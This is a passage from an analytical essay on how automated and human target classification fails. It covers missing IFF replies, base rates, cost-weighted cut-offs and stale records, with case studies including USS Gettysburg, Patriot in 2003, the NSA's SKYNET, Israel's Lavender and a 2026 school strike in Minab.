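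These presumptions apply only when somebody is in doubt, and negation as failure removes the doubt before a person sees it. The officer reads "hostile" on her screen. If the screen showed "fast, inbound, never called", she would have an obvious reason to hesitate, and the presumption could apply.

States also disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The United States has never ratified the Protocol. Earlier editions of the Department of Defense's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. They argued that such a presumption might demand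 more certainty than war allows and could encourage defenders to mix their forces with civilians.

The department reversed this position in July 2023. The revised manual requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This largely answers the worry about certainty, since information can "indicate" something without proving it, but it leaves open what counts as information. If an officer treats the label "hostile" as information that indicates a military objective, a query that nobody sent could be enough to rebut the presumption. To prevent that, the officer has to examine the observations behind the label and disregard any condition based on missing data.

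### USS *Gettysburg*

The presumption of civilian status does not protect friendly military aircraft, such as the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. Their crews depend on the default classification their own side uses for unidentified aircraft.

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One missile hit a jet after both crew members ejected, and rescuers recovered them. The other missile missed the second jet by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser's crew also tracked a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

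The sailors on watch believed the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement attacking the carrier's strike group (the carrier and its escort ships). They had reason to expect such missiles. The strike group had shot down two of them and two attack drones around that time, a US official told TWZ in *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

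The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that several of the aids that should have identified the jets were not working properly, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Marine Corps Times.

| Aid | Condition that night |
|---|---|
| The cruiser's IFF equipment | Not working at the time of the shots, after intermittent faults throughout the cruise |
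| Link 16, a data link through which units share positions and identities | Degraded for weeks, and down for about three hours earlier that evening |
| The cruiser's main air-search radar | Reduced coverage during a helicopter landing, until shortly before the shots |
| The radar on an E-2D Hawkeye, an early-warning aircraft overhead | Faulty |

The sailors on duty did not know that the IFF had failed. They had taken over during a shift change while the jets were returning, and the jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, according to The Washington Times (2025). Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. A missing reply is evidence about an aircraft only if the equipment works, so a sailor who wrongly believes that it does will read the missing reply as the aircraft's failure to answer.

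The crew also made its own closed-world assumption. According to Marine Corps Times, observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. If that had been true, they could have correctly inferred that any aircraft still in the air was not friendly. But their information about which aircraft were in the air was incomplete, and they didn't know it. The cruiser had taken no part in planning that night's strikes, and its crew did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return.

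Other people in the strike group had better information. The group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the display colour for friendly forces, on a contact identified as a cruise missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain could have halted the engagement but gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after it was first reported. Investigators concluded that sailors on watch across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the shot at the second jet.

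Investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said that action at several levels could have prevented it. He had a poor understanding of the situation, and his team was unable to help him correct it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), focuses more on people than on equipment. It cites too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not speak up firmly enough when something looked wrong.

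The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile, but the *Gettysburg*'s screens initially showed the jets as "unknown", which was accurate. People then judged them to be enemy missiles, so the software's default does not seem to have been the main problem on the *Gettysburg*. It is hard to say how much the missing identification contributed to that judgment and how much the jets' flight paths did, because the Navy redacted many of the report's conclusions.

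Standing instructions may have encouraged it. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of the same general type, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that ships defending a group under attack must engage anything "not positively identified as friendly". Eyer's essay is an opinion piece written before the Navy released its findings, so it is weak evidence of what the orders were that night. If he is right, the crew was working with the broader of the two phrases, which describes 28 boats out of 40.

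Such an instruction can be defended because a cruise missile leaves a crew very little time and never identifies itself, so ships that waited for proof of hostility could lose hundreds of sailors. But the instruction doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. People on the carrier that was about to land the jets knew they were friendly, but the cruiser's crew did not. Eyer says that one of those people announced it on the air-defence radio circuit, but the message didn't get through. The investigators measured the captain's decision against the "totality of information available" to him. By that standard, a crew can't treat a contact as unidentified just because it can't identify the contact itself. It has to ask the others first if there is time, as there was that night.

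The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the cruiser's combat system. Officials told reporters that the IFF problem had also affected other types of ship. Repairs will make blanks rarer, but the screen would still need to distinguish "no reply" from "equipment not working", so that a tired sailor who has just come on watch doesn't have to remember what a blank means.

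### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Official findings on the three US F-15Es that Kuwaiti air defences shot down in March 2026 are much less detailed. Schogol's *3 F-15s crash in Kuwait in possible ‘friendly fire’ incident* reported that the cause was still under investigation. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, lists all three as friendly-fire losses. This listing confirms that friendly forces shot them down but doesn't explain the mistake.

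Unnamed sources told American journalists that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter may have fired three missiles while responding to activity in the area, possibly Iranian drones, according to Ryan in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. Officials had not confirmed this, and Central Command declined to comment. Even if the account is correct, it doesn't show whether the pilot had a failed IFF reply, a wrong radar identification or no identification at all, so the case isn't evidence for or against any particular default.

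### Exceptions that protect

An exception can also fail because information is missing. Take an order to attack every vehicle on a road unless it carries a red cross. In symbols, such a rule has the form

∀x ((Meets(x) ∧ ¬Exempt(x)) → Hostile(x))

where Meets(x) stands for all the ordinary conditions. Under negation as failure, a vehicle is not exempt unless the software can establish that it is. An ambulance with mud over its cross gets the same treatment as a lorry full of ammunition. This is the logical core of Moyes's objection that "unless" clauses make protected people prove their status.

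The standard reply is that an added exception, like any condition joined with "and", can only narrow a rule, however bad the detector is. If the camera never recognises a red cross, the rule covers exactly what it covered before. A faulty exception might wrongly exclude an attacker, but it can't cause the software to mark an ambulance that the old rule would not have marked.

That argument is valid, but it assumes that nothing else changes. Suppose the harbour rule applies to the north channel and wrongly marks 4 boats a week, one of which is a rescue launch. An exception for rescue craft brings the errors down to 3. The commander, reassured, extends the rule to the south channel, where it wrongly marks 6 more, for a total of 9. The exception narrows the rule, but the commander's trust in it, which Moyes warned about, puts more crews in danger than before.

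The reply can also fail inside the software, if some other rule depends on a vessel *not* being hostile. For example, a second rule, meant to catch raiders, might classify any silent boat as hostile if it is alongside a vessel that is not hostile. Suppose a rescue launch comes in at 25 knots with a silent fishing boat strapped to its side. The radar has not measured the fishing boat's own speed, and the software treats it as not fast. Without the exception, the harbour rule marks the launch as hostile, so the raider rule doesn't apply to the fishing boat. Adding the exception means the launch is no longer hostile, so the raider rule now marks the fishing boat as hostile.

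Missing information causes a simpler problem when an exception has its own exception. Adding "unless it is a rescue launch" to a rule for identifying hostile vessels narrows the rule, but adding "except when the launch is missing from today's duty roster" widens it again. If a clerk then leaves a rescue launch off the roster, the system can classify it as hostile.

The reply holds if the domain, the other conditions and the way commanders use the rule all stay the same, and if no other rule treats the absence of a "hostile" label as a condition. A reviewer can check for effects on other rules by running the same tracks through the whole rule set with and without the exception, and looking for any track that is classified as hostile only when the exception is included. It is harder to check whether the exception changes what commanders do. If they would deploy the system anyway, the exception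 can only help. But if they would deploy it only with the exception, the system should be compared with having no system, and Moyes's objection is nearly as strong as before.

### No-strike lists

A no-strike list is a database of exceptions: hospitals, schools, religious sites and other places that forces may not attack. Planners compare proposed targets with it. Unlike camera-based detection of a red cross, the list doesn't depend on people on the ground displaying anything. But someone has to enter each place, and a clinic that opened last month may not be listed.

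The closed-world assumption has opposite effects when applied to target lists and no-strike lists, which record protected places. A building mistakenly left off a target list is spared if the force attacks only what is listed, but one left off a no-strike list may be destroyed if the force attacks anything not listed. Absence from the no-strike list means only that nobody has recorded a reason to protect the place, so it can't replace a finding that the place is a military objective. Arkin's ethical governor took the safer approach by requiring a positive reason to attack.

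Even a correct entry on a no-strike list has to reach the people who fire. On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but US Central Command's investigation found that the crew had taken off early, without the list, and had mistaken the hospital for a building that Taliban fighters had seized. Before firing, the crew sent its headquarters the coordinates of the building it was about to attack. General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, said the headquarters had access to the list but did not realise that the coordinates matched an entry on it.

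## Rare targets, large populations and the choice of cut-off

Most of the vessels that a rule marks as hostile can be harmless, even when no information is missing. Suppose the harbour's transmitter works, the operator calls every boat, and the software attaches every reply to the right track. The rule will still misclassify a small share of the harmless boats, and when there are very many harmless boats, those errors can easily outnumber the attackers.

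### The harbour rule over 10,000 passages

Suppose vessels make 10,000 passages into the harbour in a year, and 10 of these are attacks. The harbour rule catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly marks 0.5% of the other passages as hostile.

| | Attacks | Other passages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked hostile | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
| Not marked | 1 | about 9,940 | about 9,941 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

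The rule's precision is the share of the vessels it marks as hostile that really are hostile. Here it is 9 out of 59, or about 15%, so about 85% of the vessels labelled "hostile" on the screen are harmless.

The 50 false alarms are only 0.5% of the 9,990 harmless passages, but 85% of the 59 alarms. An officer deciding whether to fire needs the second figure, though a company selling the software has an obvious reason to quote the first. Overall accuracy is even less informative. The rule classifies 99.5% of all passages correctly, but software that never marked any boat as hostile would classify 99.9% correctly while missing every attacker.

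Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the domain that is in fact hostile. Suppose a war brings 1,000 attacks in 10,000 passages, and the rule's two error rates stay the same. It now marks 900 attackers and 45 other vessels, so its precision is about 95%. Nobody has improved the rule. (It also misses 100 attacks instead of one.)

The rule marks 90% of attackers and 0.5% of other vessels, so an attacker is 180 times as likely to be marked as another vessel, and a mark multiplies the odds of an attack by 180. Odds of 1 to 999 become 180 to 999, a probability of 15%. Odds of 1 to 9 become 180 to 9, or 95%. A marked vessel is more likely than not to be an attacker only if there is more than one attack for every 180 other passages, or about 55 attacks in 10,000 passages.

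A test can therefore greatly overstate a rule's precision. If the navy holds an exercise in which half the boats play attackers, the same rule will have a precision of over 99%. The navy can still use the exercise to measure the two error rates, provided the harmless boats in it behave like real ones, but it must then recalculate the precision for the actual harbour.

### Deriving a cut-off

The officer could reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but the rule would then miss more attackers. Decision theory gives a way to weigh these two errors against each other. Suppose the software calculates a probability p that a vessel is hostile. Let C_false be the loss from marking a harmless vessel as hostile and C_miss the loss from failing to mark a hostile one, and assume for now that correct decisions cause no loss.

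1. If the officer marks the vessel, it is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false.
2. If the officer leaves it unmarked, the expected cost is p × C_miss.
3. Marking is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss.
4. Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_miss).

So the officer should mark the vessel as hostile only if

**p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)**

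If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. It is lower if misses are worse and higher if false alarms are worse. How bad each error is depends on what the label permits, as these invented figures show.

| What the label permits | C_false | C_miss | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a patrol boat to look | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Firing at the last possible moment | 50 | 50 | 50% |
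| Firing while there is still time to hail the boat again | 90 | 10 | 90% |

A boat that the harbour rule marks in peacetime has a 15% chance of being an attacker, which is high enough to justify sending a patrol but far too low to justify firing. With 1,000 attacks a year, the chance is 95%, which exceeds all three cut-offs. The boat's speed, heading and silence are the same in both cases, so no fixed threshold such as 20 knots can be right for both.

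The formula requires values for the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, which no sensor measures. Commanders and governments have the authority to set these values through the rules of engagement, but they seldom have reason to write down a number. A programmer who leaves the cut-off at 50% because it looks neutral has implicitly decided that killing a fishing crew is exactly as bad as missing an attack. The formula can be rearranged to show that a cut-off of t implies a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm, so a cut-off of 10% implies that a miss is nine times as bad. Commanders should not use a cut-off if they would not endorse the ratio it implies.

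The formula requires a probability, but many systems produce only a score. A score of 80 out of 100 might mean an 80% or an 8% chance that a vessel is hostile, and the only way to tell is to check what proportion of vessels that scored 80 turned out to be hostile. The formula also adds together harms to different people. A false alarm mostly harms the fishing crew, while the people choosing the cut-off are more likely to be aboard the ship that a missed attacker would hit, so they may overestimate C_miss even in good faith.

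The formula can also conflict with the law. If C_miss is large enough, it favors firing at a boat with a 1% chance of being hostile, which the presumption of civilian status is supposed to prevent. The formula also compares only firing and not firing, when the best option is often to look again. If a second check is easy, it helps more than carefully calculating which guess to act on.

### Patriot's 41,000 friendly flights

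During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries had very few real targets among a great many friendly aircraft. In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, according to the unclassified summary of an investigation by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The Board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly aircraft to each enemy missile.

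The Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine incoming missiles did any damage. But Patriot crews also fired on two friendly aircraft, the Tornado ZG710 and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

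Patriot units engaged two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. The coalition had about 60 of these units, so the Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft and that even very unlikely failures could lead to a loss. Yet 2 of the 11 engagements in its summary, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and everything else had gone the same way, the share would have been about 0.2%, and the same settings would have looked well chosen.

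(The 4,000-to-1 ratio isn't quite the base rate that the software faced. Most of those flights would never have resembled a missile to any battery, and the summary does not count the ones that did.)

The Board identified three shortfalls:

- The encrypted IFF performed "very poorly". This had already happened in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- The various air defence systems did not share and match their tracks well enough, so a battery could be "very much alone".
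- Patriot's operating procedures, displays and software were a poor match for the war. Operation was largely automatic, which is what a heavy missile attack would require.

The last of these is largely a base-rate problem. The designers had prepared for many missiles, but the crews faced nine. The Board recommended fixing the IFF and giving operators more control. It also recommended safe return corridors, which would keep friendly aircraft out of a battery's domain and so leave fewer of them to misclassify. Giving operators more control is difficult, because the Board expected future wars to involve missiles and enemy aircraft at the same time, which would leave operators less time to use it.

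Outside experts suggested further causes. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist, conjectured that batteries close together had picked up one another's radar signals and generated false targets. If so, each extra battery may have increased the error rate as well as the number of chances for error. The Board's summary doesn't confirm this, and the full report is classified.

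### The Navy F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, two Navy F/A-18s were returning to their carrier from near Karbala, Iraq. A Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and told the air defence command centre, which also designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The centre ordered two launches, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official finding that the matching reports had made the operators "increasingly confident". Central Command's public summary did not explain how the operators had mistaken an aircraft for a faster missile.

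More confidence would have been reasonable if the reports had been independent. Suppose the odds that a track is a missile are 1 to 1,000, and that a battery is 100 times as likely to report a missile when there is one as when there is none. A single report raises the odds to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. A second, independent report raises them to 10 to 1, or about 91%. But if whatever misled the first battery would also mislead the second, the probability stays at about 9% after the second report.

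Both batteries were the same type of system and were tracking the same aircraft, so they could make the same error for the same reasons. The command centre's agreement was worth even less as confirmation, because the first battery had already told the centre what it thought the aircraft was. A report from a system with different sensors or information, such as a radar plane that had been following the F/A-18, would have been a much better check.

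### SKYNET

Finding rare targets accurately is even harder when the population is a whole country's phone users. SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme, searched Pakistani phone records. Its slides date from June 2012, and Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* notes that outsiders don't know whether the agency later refined or abandoned the method. The slides are of historical interest because they include the agency's own error rates.

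NSA's *SKYNET* (2012) describes a search for couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. Analysts used 80 features, covering such things as travel and calls, to look for phones that were used like known couriers' phones. The search covered about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. For the test, the analysts had seven known couriers' phones. They held back each one in turn, trained a program to distinguish the other six from 100,000 randomly chosen phones, and checked whether it could find the one held back. They assumed that the random phones belonged to innocent people.

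With the cut-off set so that the program missed half the couriers, it wrongly marked 0.18% of the other phones. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", and this rate fell to 0.008%. Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were, so the last column below is calculated for an assumed 100 couriers, of whom the program found 50.

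| False-positive rate | False alarms in 100,000 phones | False alarms in 55 million phones | Precision with 50 couriers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 180 | 99,000 | about 0.05% |
| 0.008% | 8 | 4,400 | about 1% |

Grothoff and Porup (2016), in *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, get a figure of 15,000 by applying the lower rate, 0.008%, to the entire population of Pakistan, including people whose phones the agency had not analysed. The same rate gives 4,400 for the phones it did analyse, and some of those may have shared an owner.

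Both rates are based on little evidence. The lower one amounts to eight phones out of 100,000, and the miss rate depends on seven couriers. The slides describe holding each courier back during training, so the result for the seven doesn't seem open to an objection from Patrick Ball, a statistician who told Grothoff and Porup that the results would be worthless if the agency had tested the program on its own training records. But all seven came from one known group, so finding the seventh shows that the program can recognise that group and is little evidence that it can recognise couriers who live differently. The results also depend on which innocent phones are used, since an earlier, simpler detector did much worse when the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in the region.

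The main dispute is over what the programme was for. Grothoff and Porup treat its output as a likely source of a kill list and suggest that thousands of innocent people may have died, though they concede that they don't know whether analysts reviewed the results. The slides describe a search for couriers and don't mention strikes. They measure success by how many high-scoring phones the agency had already "tasked", a term that The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist as Al Qaeda Member* (2015) takes to mean surveillance. The Intercept, which first published the slides, also notes that the CIA found Osama bin Laden by tracking a courier. An agency looking for a courier's employer can gain far more by following the courier than by killing him.

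Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations. SKYNET may have contributed to some strikes, but the slides don't establish that it did. If the output was a list of phones to watch, C_false was the harm of spying on thousands of innocent people, which is serious but much less serious than killing them.

George Danezis, a security researcher, raised another possibility, that the agency may have applied the program only to people within two steps of someone already under suspicion. If that group had 50,000 phones, 80 of them couriers', the program would find 40 of the 80 and, at a false-positive rate of 0.008%, wrongly flag only 4 others, for a precision of 91%. The real precision would probably be lower, because people who deal with couriers are more likely to use their phones the way couriers do.

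SKYNET's most famous result concerned a journalist, Ahmad Zaidan, who was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad and later a plaintiff in *Zaidan v. Trump*. Of the phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score was probably his. The slides list him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. He already had a watch-list number, so The Intercept concluded that the accusation predated SKYNET. His high score therefore matched an existing suspicion, and the analysts presented it as a demonstration of what the program could do.

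Their main field result has the same weakness. The agency had already tasked 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones, when chance would have produced fewer than one. The scores were clearly related to whom the agency suspected, but this result does not show whether those suspicions were correct. The other 479 phones could have belonged to undiscovered couriers or to lorry drivers.

### Lavender

Most of the public account of Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers whose names are not public. They spoke to the journalists behind +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published with the news site Local Call about six months into the Gaza war. All six had served in the war and said they had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. In their account, the process went as follows:

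1. The software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
2. It looked for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
3. The army chose a cut-off, and anyone above it became a potential target.
4. An officer checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each.
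5. Other software raised an alert when the man entered his family's home, and the air force bombed it, usually at night.

+972 Magazine obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military data-science centre described a system that rates people by their resemblance to known militants. He said that his unit ranked the results and set the threshold, and that people made the final decisions. The lecture supports the claims that the system scored people and that the cut-off could be moved, but the error rate, the 20-second figure and the number of people marked all rest on testimony from unnamed officers.

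The officers said Lavender was an auxiliary tool before the war. About two weeks in, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and found Lavender 90% accurate. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At its peak, Lavender had marked 37,000 people. If 10% of them were errors, it had wrongly marked 3,700 people.

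This 10% is a share of the people marked, so it corresponds to a precision of 90%. It can't be compared directly with SKYNET's 0.008%, which is the share of innocent people wrongly marked. Wrongly marking 3,700 of the roughly 2.27 million people who were not militants would give a false-positive rate of about 0.16%, close to SKYNET's higher figure.

Random error is a minor concern, because with a sample of 300 people the true figure would probably lie between about 87% and 93%. The checkers' definition of a correct classification matters much more. +972 Magazine describes the sample as testing affiliation with Hamas, but it also paraphrases a senior officer, "B.", as saying that the remaining 10% were not in the military wing at all. These tests differ because Hamas governed Gaza, so a policeman on its payroll could count as affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing.

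The training labels had the same ambiguity. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and Internal Security Ministry employees. Software that learns from such examples will give high scores to people who communicate like civil servants. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted those people in their sample as correct identifications.

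Lavender also sometimes marked people by mistake who shared a name and nickname with a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. B. said the most common mistake occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. The check in step 4 could not detect this if the new owner was also a man.

Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes on junior militants to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians each. The formula for the cut-off assumed that correct decisions cost nothing, which is plainly false here. If a strike on a real militant also does harm H to other people, the same derivation gives a higher cut-off:

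**p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss − H)**

With C_false and C_miss both at 20, increasing H from 0 to 15 raises the cut-off from 50% to 80%. If H is as large as C_miss, no probability is high enough to justify an attack. The law applies its own test, prohibiting attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

Some of the officers defended the system. One argued that an army at war has no time to investigate every junior militant, so it has to accept a margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He has a point about grieving soldiers, but the people who chose the labels and the cut-off had also lost friends. The mechanism also replaced the army's earlier procedure for human targets, a lengthy investigation of each person, which was slower and more careful than a soldier's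 instinct.

The Israeli military rejected the account, telling +972 Magazine that it does not use AI to identify people as militants, that its tools only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful. It also denied that a kill list existed and said that it assesses each target individually. According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the military describes the software as an intelligence-management tool that finds correlations in data. The disagreement is partly about words, since a tool that "assists" can still produce the list from which officers choose. But the military and the officers also contradict each other on whether an analyst examined the evidence for each person, and no public record establishes which account is correct.

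The officers' accounts also differ on timing. One said that mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two of the war, while others said that the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks in. They agreed that the army was no longer generating junior targets in this way by the time of publication in April 2024.

Later publications have added more context than independent measurement. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) treats Lavender's ratings as problematic and risky. It draws on interviews, official statements, press reports and material that the Israeli military had published online, apparently by mistake. Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, argues that such systems let states blame civilian deaths on algorithmic error. That excuse would be especially weak if the software had marked the person killed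 only because an officer had lowered the cut-off. Neither publication gives a new error rate to compare with the officers' 10%.

An earlier Israeli system shows why such a rate is hard to obtain. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) describes an after-action report on targeting software used in a conflict two years earlier. The developers had plenty of examples of targets, but the military had not kept records of the candidates its analysts rejected, which biased the training. Likewise, harbour staff who kept records only of attack craft could not work out how many fishing boats their rule would mark.

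### When commanders want more targets

B. told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors kept shouting for more targets. A hypothetical example shows how lowering the threshold affects precision. Suppose a system has scored a population, and a later investigation identifies the fighters.

| Score | People | Fighters | Fighters in this band | Fighters among everyone at or above it |
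|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% |
| 80–89 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 63% |
| 70–79 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 22% |

If commanders demand 500 targets a day and staff start with the highest scores, the top band lasts two days and the second lasts four. On the seventh day, staff reach the people who scored in the 70s, and about 450 of that day's 500 targets are not fighters, even though the software has not changed. A sample check that found 90% precision in the top band is still accurate for that band, but it does not apply to the people now on the list.

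After the cut-off drops to 80, 63% of everyone marked is a fighter, but only half of the people just added are. Anyone deciding whether to lower a cut-off should look at the proportion of fighters among the people the change would add, which the overall average does not show.

A quota also changes the implied weight of a wrongful attack relative to a miss, without anyone discussing it. A cut-off of 90% implies that a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a miss. Attacking a group in which 10% are fighters makes sense only if a miss is at least nine times as bad as a wrongful attack. The ratio has shifted by a factor of 81 within a week, only because fewer names were left on the list.

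Commanders can get more targets by broadening the definition of a target, without changing the score. B. said that when the army defined "Hamas operative" more widely, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Demand also affected the later stages. Another officer said he once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. RUSI suggests that pressure to approve many targets probably also contributed to the hurried reviews. If so, the pressure lowered the precision of the list and left less time to find its mistakes.

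There can be good reasons to lower a cut-off. If an enemy is about to launch an offensive, a missed fighter may do far more damage than usual, so C_miss rises and the formula gives a lower cut-off. New intelligence might also show that people with a certain score are more dangerous than previously thought. A shortage of targets provides neither reason. It may even mean that fewer fighters remain, in which case the base rate has fallen and the same score is weaker evidence than before.

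## Classifications that outlast the facts

A target list can become less accurate even if nobody lowers its cut-off, because correct labels can become stale. Some of the people Lavender marked had merely acquired a phone that used to belong to a militant. The phone's label was correct at first but became wrong when the phone changed hands, although nothing in the database had changed.

How quickly a label can go stale depends on what it describes.

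| Label | What makes it wrong | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Military building | The unit moves out and a clinic moves in | Months or years |
| Member of an armed group | He leaves the group | Any day, perhaps without outsiders knowing |
| Militant's phone | He gives it to his son | A minute |
| Combatant in battle | He surrenders, or a wound puts him out of the fight | Seconds |

A nearby soldier can see a fighter drop his rifle, and from then on the law forbids shooting him. Slow changes are easier to miss, because a building can change use over several years without giving anyone at a planning desk a reason to look. An outdated record can also produce a false negative, as when troops move into an empty school that is still listed as civilian.

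### Errors in the rule and errors in the record

Suppose a navy's rule marks every enemy fuel store as hostile, and planners attack a shed that was recorded as a fuel store but is actually a fish market. An investigator can find out whether the rule or the record was at fault by applying the rule to the true facts. The rule would not mark a fish market as hostile, so the error was in the record. In the case of the fishing boat that ran ahead of the storm, the error was in the harbour rule, because the boat really was fast, inbound and silent and would be marked as hostile even if every record were perfect.

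The fuel-store rule has no place for a date. Adding a time t gives

∀x ∀t (FuelStore(x, t) → Hostile(x, t))

If the shed was a fuel store in 2019, this formula implies that it was hostile in 2019 but implies nothing about 2026. To infer that it is still hostile in 2026, the software must also assume that things stay as they were unless somebody has recorded a change. Logicians call this assumption inertia. It is the closed-world assumption applied to change, and it is reasonable only where somebody would notice a change and record it.

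In practice, errors in the record and errors in the rule overlap. The software can only check whether a record lists the shed as a fuel store, and whoever wrote the rule chose to accept records of any age. Requiring an observation from the past two years would have excluded the old record. The navy can therefore fix the problem by correcting the record or by changing which records the rule accepts.

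### How a label loses its date and its reasons

Copying makes stale labels harder to recognise. The shed's record might have passed through three systems.

| System | Entry |
|---|---|
| Analyst's report, March 2019 | Long shed by the east quay. Two navy fuel lorries outside on two days. Probably a fuel store. Look again within a year |
| Planning database, June 2021 | East quay shed. Naval fuel store. Updated June 2021 |
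| Target list, February 2026 | East quay shed. Hostile. Updated February 2026 |

The planning database has no field for doubts or reasons, so the first copy omits the word "probably" and the mention of the lorries. Each system also dates the entry to when it was copied, so a seven-year-old observation looks new. An officer who reads the target list can't tell that the label depends on two lorries. If the analyst learns that the navy has left and corrects her report, the copies don't change. An officer who then compares the target list with the planning database will find the same label in both, but this isn't evidence that the label is right, because one was copied from the other.

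### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval compound.

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) adds that builders seem to have finished the walls by 2017, and that a 2018 image shows bright paint, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website. The base remained a military site and, according to Military Times, was less than 100 yards away. If the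 target record covered the whole compound, it was still accurate for most of the site, and an analyst who checked only whether the Guards were still there would have confirmed that they were.

At least one analyst noticed the change. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that the analyst entered a remark in a digital tool in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the official database the United States uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

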